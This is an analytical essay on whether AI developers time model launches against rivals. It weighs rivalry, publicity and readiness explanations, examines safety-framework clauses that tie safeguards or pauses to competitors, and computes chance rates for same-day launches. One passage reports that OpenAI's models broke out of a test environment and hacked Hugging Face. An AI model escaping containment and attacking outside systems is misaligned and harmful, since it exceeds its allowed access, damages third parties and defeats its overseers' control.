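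The two companies' plans to sell shares followed a similar pattern. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to take the first formal step, but Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had filed confidentially with US regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters reported that each wanted to list first, partly to shape how investors would value both companies. A filing is easier to hurry than a model because it needs lawyers and accountants rather than months of training. Still, the episode shows that the people who approve launch dates care about going first.

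Others make a broader claim about the pace of the whole industry. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) argued that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic produced a race-like push toward ever more powerful models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that "everyone has an incentive to work at breakneck speed" and that a lab that slows down voluntarily worsens its own position. Amodei wrote much the same in a January 2026 essay, predicting that "the commercial race between AI companies will only continue to heat up" and arguing that only legislation can solve the problem, as quoted in a page of reading notes, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

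Amodei's testimony is useful because he runs one of the competing firms, and it isn't flattering to admit that competition makes it harder to attend to danger. But he was also arguing for a law, and the case for a law is stronger if no company can slow down alone. The same caution applies to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which found AI executives asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Neither Amodei nor these executives say that a particular model came out on a particular day because of a rival. They describe an incentive to hurry, which supports claim (d), that rivalry sets the release cadence, more than it supports any claim about dates.

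Former employees have said that safety work suffered. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), resigned in May 2024. He wrote in a post that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the post four days after the GPT-4o launch. Leike had direct knowledge and gave up a senior job.

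Leike didn't mention a rival or a date in that remark, though. A company can put products before safety because it wants revenue, its managers are impatient, or they think the risks are small. His account makes it more believable that OpenAI would cut testing to meet a deadline, but it doesn't show where the deadlines came from.

The Reuters report of September 2026 is more specific than any of this, and it conflicts with Anthropic's public position. Amodei had called on September 12 for the industry to improve AI more slowly, and within a week his company was considering a launch in response to Astra. Nolan notes that Opus 5.5 was not a major step up in capability, so releasing it didn't clearly contradict his appeal. Anthropic said that the model performed at about the level of its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. A firm could sincerely want the most advanced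 AI to improve more slowly and still time the release of its cheaper models against a rival.

### What the safety frameworks let a rival change

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rulebooks for dangerous capabilities, and both rulebooks now refer to competitors. If competitors affect release dates through safety requirements, the firms have written the conditions for that into these clauses.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

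If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the "Marginal risk" section allows it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and release evidence that they are stronger.

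The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards on one model do less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in biology rate 8 on some scale, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5, but not to 4. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, they would all stay a little above the most careless developer, which would in effect set the standard for the rest. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

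The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements only if a rival has launched a model that is dangerous and poorly protected, not merely a better one. OpenAI would still have to test its own model for dangerous capabilities, and the clause could bring a launch forward only if everything except the safeguards was finished. Confirming that a rival's protections were inadequate would also take time, so the clause is a poor explanation for two launches on the same day. And because OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, outsiders should know when it makes one.

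A less conspicuous passage in the same framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other developers that have already crossed the thresholds. The passage does not repeat the requirement to announce publicly, so a rival's earlier release could, without anyone outside OpenAI knowing, make the group slightly more willing to approve a launch.

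OpenAI published this version on April 15, 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that it came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The framework was still in force a year later, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's change went further. Its original policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training stronger models if its "AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development. On paper, then, a rival's launch could not justify releasing a model that lacked the required protections.

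Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic described a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept a list of protections it recommends for the whole industry but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

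*Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it had not made sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A firm that gives up an inconvenient promise has an interest in blaming its competitors. But if competition was the reason, this is one of the clearest cases of competition leading a firm to change its rules for deciding when to release.

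Anthropic's new policy makes a narrower promise than the one *Anthropic drops safety pledge* describes, which is to match what competitors do on safety. An appendix to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the company will do in particular circumstances, and the promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic's working test for these was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

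If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This commitment holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all the competitors with such models can make that argument for their own systems, Anthropic will delay until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. If a competitor only introduces a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort but not necessarily to delay.

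The words about losing a significant lead let rivals directly affect when Anthropic releases a model. If Anthropic were holding back a highly capable model because no competitor had matched it, and a competitor then launched an equally capable one with poor protections, Anthropic would no longer be obliged to wait. It could release its own model the next day without breaking the policy, though it would not have to. Since April 2026, Anthropic has written that it may pause in other circumstances as well.

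None of this is likely to explain the launches in the table. Twelve of the sixteen cases came before version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic wrote in that version that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". The clauses show what the firms want to be free to do if competition gets worse, but they don't record dates the firms have moved.

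### The date is publicity for a finished model

The publicity reading starts from how long a model takes to build. A firm that learns of a rival's launch a few days ahead can respond only with a model that is already finished or nearly so. An OpenAI executive made roughly this argument when she denied that the company had built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3.

Altman's DeepSeek post also makes more sense on this reading. He could promise to bring releases forward only because OpenAI already had some planned. R1 might have changed the week customers got them, but the research behind them was already done.

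Choosing the week of a launch can still be worthwhile, as Malik explained when he compared the OpenAI and Google presentations of May 2024. He called OpenAI's event "a masterclass in public relations". It was short and concentrated on one model and a demonstration that reminded people of the film *Her*. OpenAI did not mention that ChatGPT now had real-time search results. The next day, Google presented new models, an assistant, AI summaries in search, photo search, a new chip and tools for office work. Malik watched the keynote twice and took notes but found no single moment that amazed him, although he thought it was one of Google's more coherent conferences.

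Malik thought Google had let another company control the narrative. Part of the new Gemini's appeal was that it could work across text, images and video, but OpenAI had shown the same thing a day earlier, on Monday. That made Gemini seem less new to people who might otherwise have been impressed, even though the product itself was no worse.

Malik also mentioned that because OpenAI was a private company, its executives could speculate in public about the future of AI, while Google's had to worry about legal liability for what they told investors. This advantage has little to do with dates, which suggests that OpenAI might have won the week's attention even with a less provocative date. Malik also gave the product much of the credit, writing that OpenAI was succeeding because what it had was, for the moment, "stellar".

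Malik's essay is good evidence that the timing worked as publicity, but weaker evidence for the other half of the reading, that the model was already finished. A hurried launch can also succeed as publicity. Malik was judging from outside, and he did not discuss when OpenAI had completed GPT-4o or whether it had planned another date.

Timing a launch for publicity need not change the pace of releases much. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, Alder has two weeks of leeway, which is only about 8% of its six-month cycle.

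Releases now come faster, so a two-week delay can be longer than the gap between them. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Opus 5.5 on the 22nd and Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th, with only six days between the last two. But Anthropic develops several models at once, and each may have months of work behind it. Moving one release by two weeks might change the order in which customers get the models without changing how many they get in a year.

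The reading depends on what "finished" means. A film is finished when the studio has the final cut, but a firm can always test a model for another week, and it decides for itself how much testing is enough. If managers decide the model has been tested enough and then look for a date, the rival affects only publicity. If they see an attractive date and then decide that the tests already done will do, the rival has also affected readiness. Outsiders may not be able to tell which happened. A firm can also announce a model before finishing it or give it to a few users first, so publicity staff can extend the fortnight in which the model counts as ready for as long as they need.

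### Readiness sets the date

OpenAI has stated the readiness reading as a rule. It wrote in the *Preparedness Framework* that "we won’t deploy these very capable models until we’ve built safeguards" that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If OpenAI follows this rule, it can't release such a model before the safeguards are built, and a rival's conference can affect the release date only after that.

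OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in the summer of 2026, describes safety work that caused delay. OpenAI let some employees use a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company stopped their access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. A firm can't schedule time for problems it doesn't foresee, so if such problems are common, planned dates will often slip for reasons unrelated to competitors.

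Later that summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After it determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI wanted "to be extremely confident that we understand the range of capabilities" of such models.

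Pausing puts a firm at a disadvantage in a race, so this pause is better evidence than a written rule. But OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout, as Forlini reported, and it released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. Stopping the training of future models doesn't necessarily delay the next launch. It also gives a company something reassuring to tell the public after an embarrassing break-in.

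Computing capacity also limits how quickly a firm can release models. Chips that are training the next model can't also test the current one or answer customers' questions. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. After DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). A rival's launch gives a firm a reason to want more chips, but that week the firm still has to work with the ones it has.

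Governments impose limits too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rules like these add work before a launch. Harder constraints, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve a model over its test results and the US government's restrictions on other models, can delay a release for weeks or end it.

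None of these limits explains by itself why several firms would launch in the same week. The readiness reading can explain that only through causes that affect all the firms at once, such as technical progress. OpenAI wrote in the *Preparedness Framework* that it could release better models "more often than ever" because advances in reasoning let it add capabilities with less training. Its competitors were adopting similar methods, so they could all speed up without reacting to each other's launch dates. When each firm launches more often, more launches also fall in the same week by chance.

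Another shared cause is demand. Businesses were complaining about the cost of AI in September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both responded with cheaper models. OpenAI often follows a flagship with lower-priced versions, as it did with GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that OpenAI attributed the new price cuts to more efficient ways of running its models. Sol and Luna were therefore due at about that time anyway. Rivalry is still part of the explanation, since Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, described the two firms as being in a price war. But firms can compete for the same customers without choosing their launch dates because of each other.

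There is also a theoretical argument that an uneven release schedule needs no rivals. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, modeled a single firm that knows more than the public about the state of its technology and reputation. The state, written *z*, changes over time according to

d*z* = *μ*(*z*) d*t* + *φ*(*z*) d*W*,

where *μ* is its average direction, *φ* is the size of the random shocks, and *W* is the random process that supplies them. The firm can make a cheap "patch", such as a price cut or a small update, or a costlier "pivot", such as a new base model. It patches when *z* falls to a lower threshold and pivots when *z* rises to an upper one. Each action resets *z* to a new level, and then the firm waits again. The firm also controls how often it publishes results about its models, and it can choose to publish nothing for a while.

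Buhai uses these assumptions to derive a pattern of long quiet spells, small updates and occasional major releases, which resembles what AI firms do. The model also predicts that a firm will publish less just before a major release and much more when the release comes. Because the model leaves rivals out, it can't show that they don't matter, only that a burst of launches after a long silence isn't evidence of a reaction to a rival. The predicted silence is ambiguous too, since a firm that wanted to surprise a rival would also keep quiet.

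The best objection to the readiness reading comes from the firms. If tests and safeguards determined the pace, a company that wanted to go more slowly could test for longer. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Pachocki, who called racing forward at all costs "absurd", also wants tools for coordinating the pace across labs and countries. People who thought readiness already set the pace would have less reason to ask for this.

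### What would tell the readings apart

A single launch can fit more than one reading. Anthropic may have finished Opus 5.5 on its own schedule, tested it fully, and then chosen September 22 over September 29 because Astra was winning customers. The readiness reading would then explain the month, and the publicity reading would explain the day. The rivalry reading would also be right if Anthropic had planned to launch in October. Behavior may also vary between firms, and from launch to launch at the same firm.

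The three readings predict different patterns in a longer record. Clustering is the easiest pattern to check because launch dates are public. The test is whether launches coincide more often than the base rate, meaning how often they would coincide if firms chose their dates independently. If they do, and shared habits such as avoiding Fridays can't explain it, that would count against the readiness reading. It would do little to distinguish rivalry from publicity, since both predict that firms will launch close together.

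Changes of date can separate the publicity reading from the rivalry reading. If a firm moves a launch by a few hours or days and runs the same tests, publicity is enough to explain the change. If it moves the launch by several weeks and drops tests to do so, only the rivalry reading fits. Firms rarely publish the date they first planned or the tests they decided not to run.

Holding time, the interval between finishing a model and releasing it, is another clue. A racing firm has little reason to hold back a finished model. A firm seeking publicity might wait a week or two for a good date. A much longer wait would suggest that safeguards, a shortage of chips or a government delayed the release.

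Outside constraints offer something close to an experiment. When a government or a shortage holds back one firm, its rivals face less competition for a while but still have their own tests to finish. If they then slow their releases, rivalry was probably driving their pace. If the rivalry reading is right, firms should also resist limits that apply only to them and accept the same limits when their competitors must follow them too.

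| | Rivals set the calendar | The date is publicity | Readiness sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Above the base rate, including launches in the weeks after a rival's surprise release | Above the base rate, mainly on the day or eve of events whose dates firms know in advance | Close to the base rate after allowing for shared habits, technology and demand |
| Last-minute date changes | Days or weeks, mostly earlier, after news of a rival | Hours or days, earlier or later, with the model already finished | Mostly delays, after bad test results, chip shortages or government requests |
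| Testing time | Shorter when a rival has launched or is about to | The same whether or not a rival is launching | Longer for riskier models, whatever rivals do |
| Holding time | Close to zero | Days or a couple of weeks, ending near a rival's event | As long as safeguards, chips or officials require, sometimes months |
| Conduct under outside constraint | Firms ease off when a rival is held back, and resist limits that bind only them | Firms pick the best publicity date that the constraint leaves open | Firms release soon after the constraint lifts, whatever rivals are doing |

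## Whether the coincidences exceed chance

Firms that each release something every month or so will sometimes launch close together by accident. The sixteen cases of closely timed launches therefore suggest a pattern only if they exceed the number expected from the base rate.

### The base rate

Suppose one firm makes *n* launches a year and another makes *m*, each equally likely to fall on any of *D* possible days, and neither firm considers the other's plans. Any pair of launches, one from each firm, then has a 1 in *D* chance of falling on the same day. There are *nm* such pairs, so the expected number of same-day pairs is *nm*/*D*.

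The chance of at least one coincidence is about 1 − exp(−*nm*/*D*). This assumes that there are many pairs, each with a small and nearly independent chance of coinciding, so the number of coincidences follows a Poisson distribution and the probability of none is exp(−*nm*/*D*).

If two firms each make 12 launches in a year of 250 working days, the expected number of coincidences is 144/250, or 0.58, and the chance of at least one shared day is 44%. (An exact count, with each firm's launches on 12 different days, gives 45%.) Two firms that ignored each other would therefore share a launch day in nearly half of all years.

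Twelve launches per company is a reasonable figure for 2026. Anthropic made at least ten by the end of November: Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, which its *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists, plus Opus 4.6 in February, three versions of Fable, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI made at least nine. A stricter definition of a launch lowers the count. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models, and put the leading developers at four to six releases a year. With five launches each, the chance that two companies share a launch day at least once in a year falls to about 10%.

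Firms don't use all 250 days equally, though. Nine rows of the table of launches record same-day launches, some hours or minutes apart, and all nine days were a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If the five weekdays were equally popular, the chance of that would be about 1%. Counting only those three weekdays leaves about 150 possible days, which raises the expected number of same-day pairs to 0.96 and the chance of at least one to 62%.

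Many of the cases that attract comment involve launches a day apart, or a third company. Counting launches on the working day before or after as matches gives each launch up to three days to match instead of one. Including a third firm increases the number of possible pairs of firms from one to three.

| 12 launches per firm per year | 250 working days: expected pairs, chance of at least one | 150 Tuesdays to Thursdays: expected pairs, chance of at least one |
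|---|---|---|
| Two firms, same day | 0.58, 44% | 0.96, 62% |
| Two firms, within one working day | 1.73, 82% | 2.24, 89% |
| Three firms, same day | 1.73, 82% | 2.88, 94% |
| Three firms, within one working day | 5.18, 99% | 6.72, over 99% |

Allowing a one-day margin raises the chance of a match a little less in the right-hand column because no launches there fall on a Monday or Friday. In the last row, it would be surprising if three busy firms went a year without a near-coincidence.

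The closeness in hour is weaker evidence against chance than it seems. The anonymous claim that OpenAI likes to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time now has some support from a post on the company's own forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, whose title gives the launch time as "July 9 10am PT". Even if two firms launched on the same day at random times between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., they would launch within half an hour of each other 23% of the time. A gap as small as the one on February 5, 2026, is therefore about a quarter as likely as a shared day alone, and the difference would be smaller if both firms tended to launch at ten.

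### A month in the fall of 2026

One actual month shows how much the result depends on what is counted. Runeval's *Model Radar*, a timeline of AI releases that links each entry to an official source, covers September 13 to October 13, 2026, which has 22 working days if Columbus Day is included. It lists three Anthropic models: Opus 5.5 on September 22, Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Haiku 5.5 on October 7. It also lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, the day of DevDay.

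Other accounts also put the two announcements on the same day. *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* (Willison, 2026) linked to both and put OpenAI's about an hour after Anthropic's. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) covered both together that day.

OpenAI's first date misses all three of Anthropic's with probability 19/22. If it does, OpenAI's second date, which must be a different day, misses them with probability 18/21. Multiplying gives a 74% chance of no shared day, and so a 26% chance of at least one. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) treats OpenAI's launch as a reply in its headline. It may have been, but a shared day would happen by chance in about one such month in four, so it is not much evidence that OpenAI was responding.

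The result depends on whether the October 7 update to ChatGPT counts as a launch. That day OpenAI added Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT build charts, forms and small tools as part of an answer, to the already released GPT-6. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026), on the Chinese business news site Yicai, paired the update with Haiku 5.5 under a headline about two big model makers launching on the same day. If the update counts, each firm has three launch dates and they share two. There are 1,540 ways to choose OpenAI's three days out of 22, and 58 of them match at least two of Anthropic's, so the probability of this much overlap by chance is about 4%. The month's overlap is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the update counts.

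Intelligent UI could reasonably be included, because it was a headline product and a firm that wanted to distract from Haiku 5.5 could have used it as easily as a model. But anyone who counts it should count comparable changes too. Runeval leaves out Intelligent UI but lists an "ultrafast" mode that OpenAI added to GPT-6.1 Sol on October 8. Counting that as a fourth OpenAI date raises the chance of at least two shared days to 7%. Anthropic's product updates would also have to be counted, and each one would make matches more likely.

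Other choices matter about as much:

- **The margin.** Sonnet 5.5 came out the day before GPT-6.1 Sol, so with a margin of one working day both of OpenAI's model dates are hits. Nine of the 22 days are either an Anthropic date or next to one, which puts the chance of two hits at 16%.
- **The firms.** Google made two text-to-speech models generally available on September 22, a week after releasing a live voice model. Among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the chance of at least one shared day that month was 56%. Runeval doesn't follow xAI, whose Grok 4.7, according to Willison, came out on September 21.
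- **The window.** Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, noted that Fable 5.1 was only a few weeks old when Opus 5.5 arrived. A count that starts on September 1 takes in Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra. Dated by its release on September 3, Astra misses Fable 5.1, the firms share one day, and the chance of at least one is 36%. Dated by its announcement on September 1, it is a second shared day, and the chance of two is 4%.

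Like Astra, the GPT‑5.6 family has two possible launch dates. OpenAI opened a limited preview on June 26 (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and followed with the general release on July 9. Someone looking for coincidences can use whichever date fits, which gives the family two chances to match a rival's launch by luck.

Over the whole of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day at least twice, on February 5 and September 22. If each firm had 12 launches a year on random Tuesdays, Wednesdays or Thursdays, they would share at least two launch days in 25% of years. Counting Astra's announcement raises the total to three shared days, and the chance of at least that many is 7%. Counting Intelligent UI as well raises it to four, and the chance falls to just under 2%. That last figure is too low, because a definition that broad would also give each firm more than 12 launches.

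### Anthropic's releases one week after a rival's

Zhang and colleagues have the most systematic evidence of launches that follow a rival's. They call a version "frontier" if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of the versions available that week. The part of their data rebuilt from archived web pages contains thirty frontier versions, including eight from Anthropic. The median one arrived one week after a rival's frontier release. Zhang and colleagues infer that some of what looks like rivals taking customers from Anthropic is really Anthropic responding to rivals.

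The archived data cover about 116 weeks, in which the other developers released 22 frontier versions, or one every 5.3 weeks on average. If those releases came at random and Anthropic ignored them, the time since the last rival release, measured at each Anthropic release, would follow an exponential distribution. Its median would be the average gap multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 3.7 weeks. The observed median is a week, little more than a quarter of that.

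But there are only eight cases. By chance, an Anthropic release would follow a rival's within a week 17% of the time. For the median gap across eight releases to be a week or less, about half of them must be that close, and there is about a 1% chance of that. This would be fairly strong evidence against chance if the one-week figure were exact.

The data are weekly, however, so two releases in neighboring weeks might be three days apart (Friday to the following Monday) or 11 days apart (Monday to Friday of the next week). If a recorded gap of one week can mean anything up to two weeks, the chance for a single release rises to 32%, and the chance for the median of eight rises to about 11%. The result would then be only moderately unlikely by chance. Exact dates for the eight releases and their predecessors would settle which figure is closer.

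The assumption that rivals' releases come at random is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found that versions in the top quarter for capability averaged 0.54 a week, but only 24% of weeks had any. If releases came at random at that rate, 42% of weeks would have at least one. Releases bunch partly because developers launch whole families of models at once. GPT-5.6, for example, came as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna.

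Clustered releases could make Anthropic's one week more or less unusual than it appears. If the 22 rival versions came out on only 16 separate dates, the median wait expected from independent timing would be about five weeks rather than 3.7, which would make one week more unusual. But if all the firms, including Anthropic, tend to release in the same busy seasons, short gaps are normal, so one week is less unusual.

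Under a broader definition of a rival, chance is enough to explain the close timing. Zhang and colleagues also counted "comparable" versions, meaning those from other developers that were at least nearly as capable as a given flagship, and these came out more than once every two weeks. The median time since the last such release would then be less than a week and a half even if no developer was reacting to another.

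It would also help to measure the gap from each Anthropic release to the next rival one. If Anthropic times its releases to follow its rivals', the gap before each one should be unusually short and the gap after it ordinary. If the firms just tend to release in the same season, both gaps should be short.

### What else puts launches close together

The simple formula treats a launch as equally likely on every day. If the two firms instead choose day *d* with probabilities *p*<sub>*d*</sub> and *q*<sub>*d*</sub>, the expected number of same-day pairs is *nm* times the sum of *p*<sub>*d*</sub>*q*<sub>*d*</sub> over all days. This expected number rises when the firms favor the same days, whatever their reasons.

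Avoiding Mondays and Fridays raises the chance of a shared launch day substantially, from 44% to 62%. Holidays and seasons have a smaller effect. If both firms make half their launches in the busiest third of the year, perhaps to get models out before Thanksgiving and the end of December, the expected number of same-day pairs rises only from 0.58 to 0.65, and the chance of a shared day from 44% to 48%. Seasons matter more for looser coincidences, such as the run of launches in the second half of November 2025.

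Firms time launches to conferences they host, and sometimes to those hosted by other firms that sell to the same developers. Chip deliveries may also bring launches closer together. Firms that receive a new generation of chips at about the same time might start their largest training runs together and finish them within a few months of each other. This could explain why two flagship models launch in the same quarter, but not why they launch on the same day.

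Launches by one firm are not independent of each other either. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, pointed out that Anthropic had already promised the small model when it released Sonnet 5.5, and Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, reported its arrival nine days later. The three Anthropic launches in the worked month were stages in the release of one model family, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 in the same way. Two such sequences have several chances to match within a few weeks, but only if they overlap. Matches therefore come in clusters, although their average number over many years stays the same, so two or three close together are less surprising than the Poisson formula suggests.

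The way people compile lists of coincidences is a bigger problem than any of these. A launch an hour after a rival's gets a headline about the rivalry, but a launch on a quiet day gets an article about the model, and nobody later counts it as a launch that didn't coincide with another. The table of launches from 2023 to 2026 leaves out launches with no rival nearby, so it can document coincidences but can't show how often they happen.

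The nine same-day rows contain 13 pairs of firms, because two of those days had launches from three firms. As a rough comparison, if five firms each launched six times a year, always on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, chance would produce about nine same-day pairs between February 2023 and November 2026. At eight launches a year each, it would produce about 16. The table surely misses some pairs, so the true number may be well above 13, but the famous cases are no more numerous than chance could explain.

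### Dates published in advance

Averages can hide individual launches that a company timed deliberately. The best candidates are launches just before an event whose date had been public for months.

A launch on the eve of a rival's conference is better evidence of deliberate timing than a launch on the same day as a rival's surprise release, partly because there are few conferences. A firm with 12 launches spread over 250 days has a 4.8% chance of launching on the eve of one particular conference. It has the same chance of launching on the day of one particular surprise release, but a busy rival makes a dozen of those a year, and whichever one happens to coincide gets the attention. The conference was identified as a target before anyone knew what the other firm would do.

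The other reason is that a firm can only aim at a date it knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm wants to upstage a rival and has something ready half the time. Against a published date, it succeeds in about 52% of attempts, including a few by accident, which is 11 times the rate for a firm with no such intention. Against a surprise launch, it must first learn the date. If it manages that one time in five, its success rate drops to about 14%, only three times the accidental rate. A hit on a published date should therefore be much stronger evidence of deliberate timing than a hit on a surprise launch.

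The launch of GPT-4o on the eve of Google I/O in 2024 fits this description. OpenAI launched no new model on the eve of the 2025 conference. Counting both years, the chance that at least one launch would fall on the eve by accident is about 9%, which is low but not negligible. It would be higher if launches on the weekend before, the opening day and the day after also counted, and the well-known examples include launches on the weekend before and the opening day, but not the day after.

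Meta's launch of Muse Spark 1.1 alongside GPT-5.6 in July 2026 partly belongs to this group. OpenAI had given the day and hour of the general release in its forum post, so Meta didn't need a leak to know the timing. But if OpenAI set the date after the June 26 preview, Meta had at most two weeks' notice, whereas Google's rivals know about I/O months ahead. Two weeks is enough time to move the launch of a finished model, but probably not to plan a launch around the date.

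### A test that would do better

A better test would define a launch before anyone looked at the dates. One workable rule is to count the first day any customer can use a new named model. Models released together would count as one launch, and features, price cuts and previews for chosen testers would be excluded. Researchers could also run a second count that included announcements, provided they reported both results regardless of the outcome.

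The list of releases should come from the firms' own release notes and cover every launch, including minor ones. Runeval's timeline is close to this, but it covers only six providers, leaving out Meta and xAI. Its last checks of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages also failed, so it could be missing a launch from the final day.

The researchers would then compare the real calendar with shuffled ones. To make these, they would slide one firm's entire calendar forward or backward by whole weeks and count the shared days after each slide. This keeps every Tuesday launch on a Tuesday and preserves the gaps between the firm's launches. Drawing dates at random from all working days would ignore such habits, which can make launches coincide even when no firm is timing them against a rival. Limiting the slides to a couple of months either way would also roughly preserve the seasons. Launches at a firm's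 own conference should stay on their real dates. With more than two firms, each calendar would slide separately. If the real calendar has more shared days than 95% of the shuffled ones, shared habits are unlikely to be the explanation.

In the worked month, both of OpenAI's model releases fell on Tuesdays, one week apart. The window has four possible pairs of consecutive Tuesdays, and two of them include September 22, the only Tuesday on which Anthropic launched, so the chance of a shared day is one in two rather than 26%. Four pairs are far too few for a real test, but the example shows how much of an apparent coincidence can come from two firms favoring the same weekday.

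The same researchers could count how often each firm launched second, and how long after its rival. If shared habits explain the coincidences, each firm should launch first about equally often, after adjusting for its number of launches. A firm that waits for its rivals should launch second more often than the shuffled calendars predict, and a firm that prefers to launch first should do so less often.

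Such a test needs several years of data. If two firms would launch on the same day about once a year by accident, they would have to do so four times in a single year, or seven times in three years, before chance could be rejected at the 5% level. A firm that deliberately timed one launch a year against a rival could go undetected for a long time.

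## Two launches where dates were reportedly moved: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

People who worked on a launch may know how the firm chose its date, and some have talked to reporters about two OpenAI launches. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's conference in May 2024, and GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, just over three weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI reportedly brought both dates forward because of Google.

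### The days around May 13, 2024

OpenAI gave three days' notice of the GPT-4o livestream. On Friday, May 10, Altman wrote on X that the company would show something new, neither GPT-5 nor a search engine, on Monday at 10 a.m. Pacific time. Google had announced about two months earlier that I/O would be on Tuesday, May 14.

Google used the notice to post a short video between 30 and 45 minutes before the livestream. In the video, which Android Central covered that day, someone points a phone's camera at workers setting up the I/O stage and asks an AI what is going on, and the AI answers aloud. OpenAI's presenters then did much the same on air with their own phone and AI. Companies often post teasers on the eve of a conference, so the choice of day was not unusual, but the hour makes it look like Google was trying to show its AI before OpenAI did. If so, Google was counter-programming OpenAI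 that morning too, and with very little effort, since it only had to post a video of a prototype.

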